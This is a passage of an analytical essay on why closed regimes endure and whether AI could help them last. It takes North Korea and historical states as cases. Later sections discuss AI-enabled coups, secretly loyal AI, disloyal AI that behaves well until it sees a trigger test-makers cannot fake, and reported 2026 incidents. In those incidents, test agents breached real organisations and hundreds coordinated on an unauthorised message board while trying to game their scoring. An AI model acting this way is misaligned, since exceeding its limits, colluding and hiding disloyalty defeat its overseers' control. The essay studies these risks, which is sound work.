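Besides fearing the secret police, the elite have reason to stay together because they would probably fare badly if the regime fell. When the Soviet Union broke up, many of its officials became presidents or businessmen in the new states. North Korean officials would more likely end up under a South Korean government, which could put them on trial and would have little use for most of them. Some might gain from a new leader, but very few would gain enough to risk bringing down the regime.

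### Enforcing orders on the population

Under a system called *songbun*, officials class each family as politically loyal, wavering or hostile, largely according to what its ancestors did before and during the Korean War. This class affects where people may live, study and work. Byman and Lind add that the state destroyed or absorbed the groups that often lead revolutions. It took property from the owners of land and businesses, eliminated the clergy, and put students in a party youth league. People who might want to protest therefore have no organisation of their own.

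Every household also belongs to a neighbourhood unit whose head reports to the police. In July 2026, according to The Insider's *В КНДР организовали сеть доносчиков*, the police ministry ordered these heads to submit written reports on residents who still spoke of North and South Koreans as one people. The regime had dropped that idea and now called the South a hostile foreign state. A head who missed such a remark would share the speaker's punishment. The website Daily NK got this account from a single anonymous source in one province.

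The harshest punishment is a political prison camp, often for three generations of one family. A United Nations inquiry in 2014 estimated that the camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people, and found that the state was committing crimes against humanity. The inquiry relied on satellite images and the testimony of people who had escaped, because North Korea refused it entry.

Since 2020 the regime has concentrated on suppressing foreign culture. A law passed that December made watching South Korean films or programmes punishable by up to 15 years' labour, and distributing them on a large scale punishable by death. In 2023 another law made it a crime to use South Korean phrases or even the accent (Lrytas, *Šiaurės Korėjos telefonas atskleidė, kokioje aplinkoje tenka gyventi šalies piliečiams*, 2026). Such laws show that many North Koreans had been watching South Korean media.

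Phones now help enforce them. Sözcü's *Devlete 5 dakikada bir ekran görüntüsü gönderen telefon modeli ifşa oldu* describes a Wall Street Journal test of a handset smuggled out of the country. The phone took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder that the owner could not open or delete, so that police could check what the owner had been watching. When the user typed the ordinary South Korean word for South Korea, the phone replaced it with an official term such as "puppet state". It could connect only to a closed national network.

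Digital control is still incomplete. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) describes the country as moving towards a state that can watch everyone, and researchers have found cameras in schools and workplaces. But *North Korea is buying Chinese surveillance cameras* (Kim) cites poor electricity supplies and weak networks as obstacles. Daily NK reports that much of the surveillance still depends on informers, who take bribes. A family that can pay an inspector may avoid punishment for watching a South Korean drama.

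The regime closed the border in January 2020 because of Covid-19 and added fences and guards. James Heenan, who heads the UN human rights office in Seoul, says in RTTNews' *North Korea Is Constantly Changing, Like Other Countries, Says Top UN Official* (2026) that even illegal crossings have almost stopped, and that North Koreans are more cut off than at any time in the country's history. His office has to work from outside the country.

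### The famine and the markets

The famine of the 1990s was the hardest test of the regime's control at home. North Korea had depended on cheap oil and other supplies from the Soviet Union, which stopped when it collapsed. Harvests fell, and floods in 1995 and 1996 worsened the shortage. The state had fed most people through rations, but in many places it stopped delivering them.

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 1% to about 16% of a population of some 22 million. North Korean officials gave a figure of 220,000. Demographers using the 1993 and 2008 censuses estimated 240,000–420,000, and the economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimated 600,000 to a million. Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist charity, estimated 3–3.5 million. It interviewed refugees, who came mostly from the worst-hit provinces near China, and applied their families' death rates to the whole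 country, so its figure is probably much too high. The census-based estimates depend on data from the North Korean government.

In Egypt's First Intermediate Period, the kings lost tax income as governors rose to power who fed their own provinces and commanded their own troops. North Korea may have had an equivalent in 1995, when the regime disbanded the army's Sixth Corps in the hungry north-east. Some defectors say its officers were planning a coup, while others say they were only corrupt. No province broke away. The regime gave priority to the army and the capital, and foreign governments sent large amounts of food. Most hungry people put their energy into finding food or crossed into China.

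In the 1990s, foreign experts expected North Korea to collapse. In 1997 General Gary Luck, the commander of US forces in Korea, said that it would "disintegrate", and a team of US officials and outside experts predicted that it would collapse within five years. Byman and Lind report that some American officials agreed in 1994 to help provide the North with nuclear reactors partly because they thought the regime would fall before anyone had to deliver them. These failed predictions should lower confidence in any prediction that the regime is about to fall.

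The famine weakened the state's hold on daily life. People survived by trading, and illegal markets spread until the government legalised them in 2003 and began to collect fees. In November 2009 it tried to take back control by replacing the currency at a rate of 100 old won to one new won and limiting how much each household could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. Prices soared and people protested in several towns. Within months the government let the markets reopen, and it reportedly shot the official it blamed for the currency change.

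Kretchun (2017) suggests that the state also accepted phone contact between private citizens because the markets needed it. Markets made people less dependent on rations, but they also gave officials income from fees and bribes, and so a stake in the existing order. Since the pandemic, the government has restricted private trade again. One defector told the Associated Press that Covid rules had ruined her family's fishing business and that the family left by boat in 2023.

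### Allies and nuclear weapons

North Korea nearly fell to a foreign army about two years after it was founded. It invaded the South in June 1950, and by late October an American-led force had taken Pyongyang and was approaching the Chinese border. China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers and pushed that force back. The regime survived its first great crisis because a neighbour intervened, much as Venice survived after 1509 because its enemies quarrelled.

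North Korea has never been completely isolated. China signed a defence treaty with it in 1961 that is still in force. In most recent years, China has also accounted for more than 90% of its recorded trade. The Chinese government has often disliked what the Kims do, but it prefers them to a mass influx of refugees or a united Korea allied to the United States.

The regime survived its first 58 years without a tested nuclear weapon, relying on its allies and on artillery that could hit the Seoul area, where about half of South Koreans live. Its nuclear programme advanced despite diplomacy. The New York Review of Books argues that a 1994 agreement with the United States stopped the production of plutonium, though North Korea secretly kept enriching uranium. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 and its sixth in 2017. Outside experts estimated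 in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. A 2022 law orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the leadership. The law is meant to deter anyone from trying to kill Kim first.

Russia became a second protector in June 2024, when Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a treaty that commits each country to help the other without delay if someone attacks it. Since October 2024 North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to support Russia's war against Ukraine, according to South Korean intelligence figures in AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). The Korea Herald reports that North Korea has also sent millions of artillery shells, and that around 200,000 North Koreans now work in Russia and China.

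These arrangements ease Caplan's dilemma. Russia and China can supply technology, fuel and money without exposing North Koreans to a free society. Workers and soldiers sent abroad still see countries much richer than their own, but they live under close supervision and their families stay at home, much as the lords' wives and heirs stayed in Edo. Russia's support depends on its continuing need for shells and soldiers, and North Korea's economy suffered badly when it lost Soviet support in the 1990s.

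### What the regime does with AI

Kim treats AI mainly as a way to improve weapons. State media reported that he oversaw tests of attack drones with AI in March 2025. *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026) reports that he asked for AI and automation in munitions factories in September 2026. The next month, according to state media, he called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and made the use of advanced AI in unmanned weapons a top priority. State media are the only source for most of this, and a demonstration in front of the leader is weak evidence of how a drone would perform in a war.

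Access to computer chips is the main limit on AI in North Korea. According to Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian*, sanctions force the country to smuggle its electronics or import them from Russia and China. Help with skills is easier to get. The Russian and North Korean education ministers have agreed to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

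North Koreans also use foreign AI to earn money. The AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. The regime takes most of the wages from such jobs.

There is less evidence that AI helps the regime to control its own people. Yeni Akit's *Kuzey Kore'de sessizliği sağlayan sistem* mentions a 2026 UN finding that facial recognition cameras had come into use, but the summary is second-hand and gives no numbers. The phone that takes screenshots doesn't need AI, and for now a police officer or an informer has to look at the pictures.

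### Do nuclear weapons answer Caplan?

Caplan published the core of his argument on the blog Econlib (2005), a year before North Korea's first nuclear test. His prediction depends on rich countries being able to remove a backward regime "at little risk to themselves". Nuclear weapons make the risk high however rich the attacker is. A country thirty times as rich can build far better tanks and aircraft, but losing Seoul would be as unacceptable to it as to a poor country. The bomb is 1940s technology, and a state can build it by concentrating people and money on one goal. Caplan says that totalitarian methods suit such goals, and gives Stalin's rapid development of the bomb as an example.

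Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

The shogunate lost because its lords could buy foreign rifles for themselves. The Kims have also avoided this danger, because North Korean provinces have no armies or treasuries of their own and only the central government can get nuclear weapons.

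But nuclear weapons directly protect a regime only against attack. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 warheads when it collapsed in 1991, and they were no help against a reforming leader, a failing economy and republics that wanted to leave. Warheads also cannot keep out South Korean television dramas. The bomb therefore addresses the military danger Caplan describes, but not the danger from ideas. It may still reduce the second danger indirectly, by removing the military disadvantage of isolation and so letting the Kims isolate the country more strictly than they otherwise could. Strict isolation works only as long as the elite accept living in a poor country.

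The military protection may not last either. A deterrent works if enough missiles would survive a first strike and get through the defences. South Korea and the United States keep improving their ability to find launchers and shoot down missiles, so North Korea has to keep up in this field even if it falls behind in all others. Its drones, submarines and ties with Russia are partly an attempt to do that.

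### How much 78 years proves

Caplan predicted that a hermit state could last a few generations. North Korea is in its third generation of rulers, so its survival is compatible with his prediction so far. It also wasn't isolated the whole time, because until 1991 it belonged to a bloc of allied communist states that traded with it and trained its students. If we count from that bloc's collapse, it has been a hermit state for 35 years.

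Two successful transfers of power are also weak evidence that the Kims have solved the problem of succession. If each transfer had a 50% chance of ending the regime, it would have survived both a quarter of the time. The Tokugawa family, by comparison, passed on the office of shogun 14 times.

North Korea has outlived the Soviet Union, which lasted 74 years, but its 78 years are short compared with the other closed regimes. About 70% of Arbesman's empires would have lasted that long. The Tokugawa shogunate reached the same age in 1681, when no lord had challenged it for decades and no Western power was threatening Japan, and it lasted another 187 years. Byzantium reached it in 408, the year a seven-year-old became emperor. Venice's closed nobility reached it in 1375, three years before a war in which Genoa nearly took the city. An observer comparing the three at that age would have had no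 good way to tell which would last longest.

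## How AI could change succession, loyalty and enforcement

The four fallen regimes and North Korea have all depended on people. Rulers died, heirs had their own ideas, and soldiers and officials could refuse an order or take a better offer. In *What the Future Holds*, a summary of his chapter on totalitarianism, Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could solve that problem and replace the people whose loyalty a regime needs.

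Most of their argument is about AI that does not exist yet, so nobody can test it directly. The evidence on present systems mainly covers surveillance of ordinary people.

### Rulers who do not age

If a ruler never died, the regime would have no succession to manage. Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI might speed up medical research enough to end ageing. Stalin had a programme to extend his life, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Caplan, a guest on its podcast, thought that if the programme had worked, Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia.

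Anders Sandberg disagreed on the same podcast. He estimated that the average dictator would gain only four years in power by not aging. The estimate comes from a Cox proportional hazards model, which measures how much a characteristic such as age raises or lowers someone's risk of losing power at any given time. *Against immortality?* quotes him as saying that dictators now last about 12 years on average, so the gain would be about a third.

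The rare, very long reigns matter more here than the average one. With the same risk of losing power every year, a ruler would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ruling for a century if reigns averaged 12 years, and about a 1 in 500 chance if they averaged 16. Sandberg also found that the risk is highest just after a dictator takes power and falls as he gets rid of his rivals, so very long reigns would be more common than this calculation implies.

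Old age may also matter more now than it did for most dictators in past data. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. One explanation he examines is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal. If so, more of them will hold power until they die.

Dictators' regimes often survive their deaths. *When Dictators Die* (2016) looked at the world's 55 dictators, 11 of whom were at least 69 and in declining health, and concluded that their deaths would probably leave their systems in place. Geddes and colleagues found that a regime is most at risk when the dead ruler had concentrated power in himself. Ending ageing would therefore help the Kims much more than it would have helped Venice, where power was shared.

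### An heir that can be copied

An AI system could also succeed a human ruler or hold power for a human heir. In a newer article, 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who leaves an AI in charge of the army, surveillance and cyber defences, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death. If the AI worked as intended, it would have no ambitions of its own, so naming it as heir would not create the crown-prince problem, and it could act as regent for a child without taking the throne.

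Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI would not age, and that if it had copies in many places, no single accident or assassin could destroy it. It would also preserve a founder's wishes in far more detail than a written text. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, and Kim Jong Un's officials can only quote his grandfather, but an institution could restart a stored mind and ask it.

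An exact copy has to stay exact for a very long time, and computer memory occasionally fails. The simplest protection is majority voting. Suppose the founder's instructions include a yes-or-no item, such as whether a daughter may inherit, and each stored copy has a 1% chance a year of flipping to the wrong answer. Once a year, a program compares the copies and corrects any copy that differs from the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

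| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong in a given year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

The storage needed rises in proportion to the number of copies, while the error rate falls exponentially. Protecting all the items in an AI system, rather than just one, therefore takes few extra copies. With a trillion items and a vote every year for a million years, 27 copies would keep the chance of even one lasting error to about 0.2%. Real hardware is much more reliable than this example assumes, and modern error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than whole copies do.

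Without the yearly repair, each copy would have about a 43% chance of being wrong after a century, and a vote would be little better than a guess. The errors also have to be independent. The vote fails if all the copies are in one building and it burns down, which is why Finnveden and colleagues want copies all over the world. It also fails if one official can change every copy at once.

### Learning without changing goals

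Error correction protects stored data and makes sure that programs run as written, but a program running as written can still change its own goals. An AI that governs a country has to learn new facts and adjust its habits, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as people's seem to be, some of that learning might change them.

They propose several safeguards. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could restart the original version of the AI, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also restart many copies and give them the same evidence in different orders. If the order changes their answers, something irrelevant is influencing them. Copies that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot. The institution could also reset AIs in routine jobs to a tested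 state as often as it liked.

If a subject still caused disagreement, a cautious enough institution could forbid its AI systems to think about it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new situation ever arose. Finnveden and colleagues note that a civilisation that did this too early might be unable to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. A regime with neighbours would be harmed much sooner, as the Tokugawa were.

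### Replacing soldiers and officials

Finnveden and colleagues argue that replacing a regime's human supporters with AI would eliminate rebellions that depend on those supporters' disloyalty, and that a large enough advantage in force would prevent other rebellions.

Many of the crises in the five regimes came from disloyalty. Romanos Lekapenos bought off a rival's officers, Egyptian governors kept the king's grain, and many of the shogun's lords held back in the war against Chōshū. A machine that did not pursue money or a province of its own would not have caused these problems. The regime would also save what it spends on loyalty, which in North Korea includes apartments and trading rights for the elite.

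Workers can also hurt a regime by refusing to work. If AI systems ran the farms and power stations as well as the army, a strike would no longer threaten the rulers. Subjects could then harm the regime only by acting against it, and Finnveden and colleagues think AI could watch for that too. They calculate what it would cost to have one human-level AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, eight of the AI chips then in use cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain.

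At that price, watching one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching all 26 million North Koreans would cost $2.3 trillion, many times the size of the country's economy, which South Korea's central bank puts at roughly $30 billion. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every ten years, so after another decade at those rates the bill would be between about $8 billion and $380 billion. These figures assume that a human-level AI could run on those chips. A regime would probably not need to watch everyone so closely, since North Korea already manages with informers who take bribes.

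### Coups with AI

A ruler who no longer needs loyal soldiers is safe only while the machines obey him and nobody else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate, and enough of them could refuse. They identify three dangers:

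- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the state's institutions.
- Someone who builds or modifies the systems could give them a secret loyalty that the people who use them cannot detect.
- A few people could have sole access to the AI systems that are best at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

They recommend that AI developers and governments train systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest capabilities among several groups.

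These dangers threaten an autocrat as much as a democracy. Human soldiers sometimes protect a ruler by refusing to join a plot. In Venice in 1355, Marino Faliero had to recruit conspirators in the shipyards, and some of them gave him away. A plotter who controlled an AI army's instructions, such as the engineer who maintains it or the minister who holds the passwords, would not have to recruit anyone. His position would resemble that of Romanos when he became commander of the palace guard.

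A ruler could divide control of the AI by requiring several people to approve any change to its instructions. The Kims do something similar by having rival security services watch one another. But the ruler would then depend again on the consent of a few people, who could combine against him. A regime that bought its AI from abroad would also have to trust the supplier.

AI might make coups rarer but more likely to succeed, because it would remove most of the people who could start one and most of the people who could expose it or refuse to join. Which effect is larger would depend on how the regime shared control of the AI, and no regime has yet tried this.

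### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on current AI concerns enforcement. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition AI in response to protests, and whether the technology worked. It combined data on nearly three million government contracts from the 2010s with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest.

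Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. It is harder to show that the purchases reduced later unrest, because places that buy more of the technology may differ from others in many ways. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside local officials' control. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets was followed by less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

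The firms that won these contracts then developed more software, both for the government and for private customers, and became more likely to export. This suggests that a regime's spending on political control can fund innovation, whereas the Tokugawa shoguns' efforts to control their lords mostly discouraged it.

The study is limited evidence of how long a regime will last. The protests were mostly local, and no province was close to breaking away. News reports miss some unrest, and officials who install cameras may become better at keeping protests out of the news. Its data predate chatbots that can read and summarise text, which have made it cheaper to monitor what people write.

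Newer work describes this wider use but measures its effects less carefully. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation in Canberra, reports that Chinese police, courts and prisons are adopting AI. It also describes work on language models for monitoring public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. If these models work, the state will no longer be limited by how many censors can read those languages. The report is better evidence of what officials want to do with AI than of whether minorities obey them more as a result.

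### Does better surveillance help a regime to last?

Caplan thinks better surveillance would help these regimes very little. Telescreens like those in Orwell's novel would make dissidents easier to find, but the Soviet Union after Stalin already kept order by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan also argued that these governments needed only a small part of their brutality to keep power, and that the rest was meant to change how people behaved. Street cameras also wouldn't find the "closet sceptic", his name for a party member who hides his doubts until he reaches the top.

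The cases in the earlier sections mostly support Caplan, since none of the four regimes fell mainly because its subjects rose against it. But an AI could monitor the elite as well as ordinary people. It could read the messages of every general and minister, and compare what they say in different places, more cheaply than any secret police could.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks AI could make regimes far more stable than past ones by monitoring in detail everything that happens in public, in the street and online. He adds that technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, and that the two effects might balance. The article also cites Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, who lists lie detection and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could make totalitarianism robust. 80,000 Hours suggests that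 a regime with a better lie detector could keep out or remove anyone who was not a true believer.

Lie detection would address the danger that Caplan describes. He thought that brain scans might one day expose closet sceptics, and in a passage he later quoted on Econlib, he suggested that a regime might instead use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party. Both ideas are speculative, and nobody has yet built a lie detector that works reliably on people who know how to beat it. A leader could also pass the test honestly and develop doubts later. Khrushchev and Gorbachev both rose through the party as apparently loyal members, and Gorbachev's ideas kept changing after he took office.

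Repression can also make a regime's AI less accurate. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the data the state collects about them contain less information. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with an experiment on AI censorship, using data on censorship in China. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate the AI was. It did worst in crises, when people suddenly wrote what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from freer countries improved the AI, which gives a closed regime a reason to keep some contact with them.

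In 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, the government relied on exaggerated reports from local officials and announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. The real figure was nearer 200 million. An AI trained on those reports would also have overestimated the harvest.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) reports a similar problem in current chatbots. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere, and the Chinese models refused to answer more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Ministers who relied on the Chinese models would be more likely to get a poor answer, or none, on the most sensitive subjects.

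Censored data is a smaller problem for some tasks than for others. Satellites can measure a harvest without relying on officials' reports, and cameras can recognise people regardless of their beliefs. But fear distorts the data most when a ruler is judging his generals' loyalty, because he depends on what they say and do under observation.

### Whether the machines would obey

Everything so far assumes that AI systems reliably do what they are told. Finnveden and colleagues call an AI aligned with an institution if it competently pursues the institution's goals and never tries to defeat them, though it may do harm by accident. They say nobody yet knows how to guarantee such alignment.

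They think that a regime which already dominated the world would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level AI, and it could ban everyone else's systems, so it could use slow and expensive ways of making its own safe. Its AI would not have to share the founders' values exactly, since human successors would not share them exactly either. They expect that the problem could be solved with enough time and money, and that machines with goals of their own would end up ruling if people deployed AGI widely without solving it.

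Rulers have lost power to their own guards before. Egypt's sultans relied on mamluks partly because these slave soldiers had no local ties to compete with their loyalty to the sultan. In 1250 mamluks killed the sultan and took the throne.

Testing an AI before giving it power would help, but Finnveden and colleagues explain why tests cannot fully rule out disloyalty. Some situations are easy for an AI to recognise but almost impossible for testers to fake, such as receiving a message that contains the two prime factors of a very large number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who do not know them cannot produce the message. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw one. The testers' best responses are to supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happens and to learn to read its internal workings.

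Developers' disclosures in 2026 show that current systems do not meet the assumption. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

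The agents in these cases were not plotting against their developers as a mamluk might have. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. But a ruler needs guards that stay within the limits he sets, whatever their motives. METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. A majority vote works only if the voters fail independently, and more than half of these agents failed together.

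Finnveden and colleagues are confident that AGI could preserve complex goals exactly, and that an institution with no military or economic rival could prevent outside disruption. They are less sure that AI could be aligned and stay aligned. They know of no specific credible objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about institutions lasting millions of years on Earth, because those could stagnate and still survive.

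They do not say that anyone will build such an institution, and they note that it would not have to be perfect from the start. A regime could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to improve its methods. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that many new means of making power last will arrive in quick succession once AI speeds up technological progress, and estimates a chance of over one in three that this process starts within ten years.

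80,000 Hours estimates that the risk of a totalitarian regime locking itself in over roughly the next century is below 1%. This is partly because it expects other people to resist, so it gives a dictator with the necessary technology only a 5% chance of succeeding in an attempt. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Both estimates are rough guesses, and they do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and outcomes. They also concern regimes that dominate much or all of the world, whereas a closed regime in one country would face rivals with AI of their own.

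## Would AI have saved these regimes?

In theory, a government with obedient AI could watch its officials closely, carry out a dead ruler's wishes and do without disloyal supporters. Whether that would have kept a pharaoh or a shogun in power depends on the problems he faced and on who else had AI.

### Changing one thing

In *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Virmajoki (2024) defends a rule for "what if" questions about the past. We find out what difference one factor made by imagining an intervention that changes that factor and has no separate effect on the others. In Virmajoki's example, a storm follows when a barometer's reading drops because the air pressure has dropped, but not when someone pushes the needle down with a finger. Only the second case shows that barometers don't cause storms.

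If Venice had AI because it had become the richest and most inventive state in Europe, and it then survived Napoleon, its wealth might have saved it rather than the AI. A fair test has to give a regime AI without changing anything else about it.

For Virmajoki, a counterfactual change does not have to be plausible, so it doesn't matter that no pharaoh could have owned a computer. The political scientist Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, calls impossible changes "miracle" counterfactuals and thinks they are useful for testing theories. He contrasts them with plausible ones, such as the archduke's car not stopping in front of his assassin in Sarajevo in 1914.

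Lebow also describes an experiment in which people read invented accounts of how patients' lives might go after therapy. These readers rated the outcomes as more likely than other people did, even after learning that the accounts were hypothetical. For the same reason, a detailed story about AI saving a dynasty will probably seem more convincing than it should.

Suppose AI arrives shortly before each crisis, with the power supply and sensors it needs. It can do any mental work as well as a person, and it obeys the government. It has no robots, because a state that alone could build any number of loyal soldiers would win almost any war, and that would settle the question. The scenario has two versions, one in which only the regime has AI and one in which its rivals have it too, including foreign states and any provincial lords with their own treasuries.

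### Egypt's governors

By the end of the Old Kingdom, too much of the king's grain was staying in the provinces. AI could have estimated each province's harvest from the height of the flood and compared it with what reached Memphis. It could also have done the work of local scribes, which would have made the governors' families easier to replace. But someone would still have had to travel south and remove a governor who, like Ankhtifi, had his own troops. The kings would probably have kept control if they had acted before the posts became hereditary. If the governors had also had AI, they could have run their provinces without help from Memphis and broken away more easily.

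Tighter control would also have made breakdowns harder to end. The three reunifications began in places that the failing government did not control, twice at Thebes and once at Sais. A king who controlled every province might have had fewer breakdowns, but there would have been no independent city like Thebes to reunify the country.

Better enforcement would not have stopped Persia, which conquered a united and fairly stable Egypt in 343 BC. If only Egypt had had AI, it could have used it to design better weapons and track the Persian army. If both had had the same AI, Persia would still have been the much larger state.

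### Byzantium's generals and its empty treasury

In 1341 the general John Kantakouzenos had his troops proclaim him emperor, and his war against the regents for the child John V ruined what was left of Byzantium. AI could have exposed his supporters early, but only if it had been clear whom it should obey, and Byzantium had no binding law of succession to settle that. AI might have shortened the war if it had obeyed only the regents, but if it had obeyed both sides, it would have made each more effective. If Serbia and the Ottomans had also had AI, they could have exploited the war more effectively.

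An AI that reliably protected emperors from their generals would also have protected bad emperors. It would have stopped the general Leo III from taking the throne in 717, a few months before the Arab siege that he defeated.

In the winter of 1203–1204, Alexios IV still owed the crusaders about 100,000 marks, or more than 20 tonnes of silver. AI could have found some unpaid taxes, but it could not have collected them from provinces that the emperor no longer controlled. It might have helped more with the defence. The Byzantines beat back the first assault on the harbour wall in April 1204, and the second succeeded partly because of a strong wind. Better troop placement might have been enough to stop it.

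The effect of AI would have depended heavily on when it arrived. In 1195 it might have uncovered the plot against Isaac II, and the crusaders would then have had no claimant to restore. With AI in 1201, the crusaders might have forecast their numbers correctly, hired fewer ships and never fallen into debt to Venice. Virmajoki calls an outcome contingent to the extent that small changes in conditions would have altered it, and by that standard the conquest of 1204 was highly contingent.

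AI might have helped Constantine XI survive the Ottoman siege of Constantinople in 1453, but he had about 7,000 defenders and could not afford to hire a cannon maker. Even if the city had held, the Ottomans could have attacked again.

### Venice's nobles and Japan's rifles

By 1797 Venice had only about 1,200 adult nobles to fill its offices and councils. AI could have done much of their work, but the French army would have been just as strong. Using AI to decipher French and Austrian letters would have been more useful, because the two powers secretly agreed in April 1797 to divide Venice's territory. If the Venetians had known in 1796 that neutrality would fail, they could have joined Austria or rearmed. But the government had done very little after Francesco Pesaro persuaded the Senate to arm the mainland in 1794, so AI would have needed to persuade people who had ignored good advice before.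 If France had AI too, Venice would have lost whatever advantage it gained.

In 1865 the Chōshū domain bought about 7,300 rifles in Nagasaki, with Satsuma as the nominal buyer. AI that compared orders with ships' movements might well have shown the shogunate where the rifles were going. The shogunate could not have tried the Scottish dealer, Thomas Glover, because the treaties left British subjects to their own consul, but its warships could have intercepted the cargo. AI could also have improved its planning for the war against Chōshū the next year. But if foreign merchants had AI, they could have sold it to the domains along with the rifles, and it would have been much easier to smuggle because one copy of a program is enough.

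The table gives two verdicts on whether AI would have let the regime meet the requirement in question. The first applies if only the regime had AI, and the second if its rivals had it too. A dash means the crisis depended mainly on another requirement.

| Crisis | Outside powers | Faction | Succession | Enforcement | Confidence in each verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, end of the Old Kingdom | – | – | – | Likely / unlikely | Low / low |
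| Egypt, 343 BC | Likely / no | – | – | – | Medium / medium |
| Byzantium, 1341 | – | – | Possible / unlikely | – | Low / low |
| Byzantium, 1204 | Possible / unlikely | – | – | – | Low / low |
| Byzantium, 1453 | Possible / no | – | – | – | Low / medium |
| Venice, 1797 | Possible / no | – | – | – | Low / high |
| Japan, 1865 | – | Likely / no | – | – | Medium / medium |

### What other states can still do

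Bostrom counts the absence of the pressures that states put on one another as a disadvantage of a singleton, because these pressures limit the harm that one badly run state can do. A closed regime faces all five of them: other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and the example of a better society may inspire reform. AI would help the regime resist some of these pressures much more than others.

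Emigration and foreign examples work through the regime's own subjects, so it could do a lot about both by using AI to watch the border and censor foreign media. It could also let in the foreign technology it wanted and try to keep out the rest. But whether another state overtakes or invades it depends on what happens in a country it does not govern. Shutting out foreigners may even make both more likely, if the regime learns more slowly as a result.

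AI could also make a closed regime fall behind much faster. If foreign military strength grew 1% a year faster than Japan's, it would take 214 years to grow 8.5-fold relative to Japan's. If AI widened the gap to 10% a year, the same change would take 21 years. Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in “most important century”* that the first country to develop AI that automates scientific research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of a lead of several centuries.

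For North Korea, the only one of the five regimes still in power, the danger is that better AI might let a richer enemy find and destroy its nuclear weapons.

### Why theories of permanent rule assume no rivals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that outsiders could not overthrow what they call a dominant institution, one that has "uncontested military and economic dominance", can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Such an institution could have far more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal machines, so it could watch everyone who might build a rival army or a weapon of mass destruction.

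Most of this argument fails for a regime with strong rivals, which cannot post a guard beside every engineer in another country. Finnveden and colleagues note that a less capable AI may not understand what a more capable one is doing, so a dominant institution might have to ban all AI better than its own. A state with strong neighbours cannot enforce that ban on them. Their argument therefore applies to a regime that has already eliminated the outside threat, and none of the five did.

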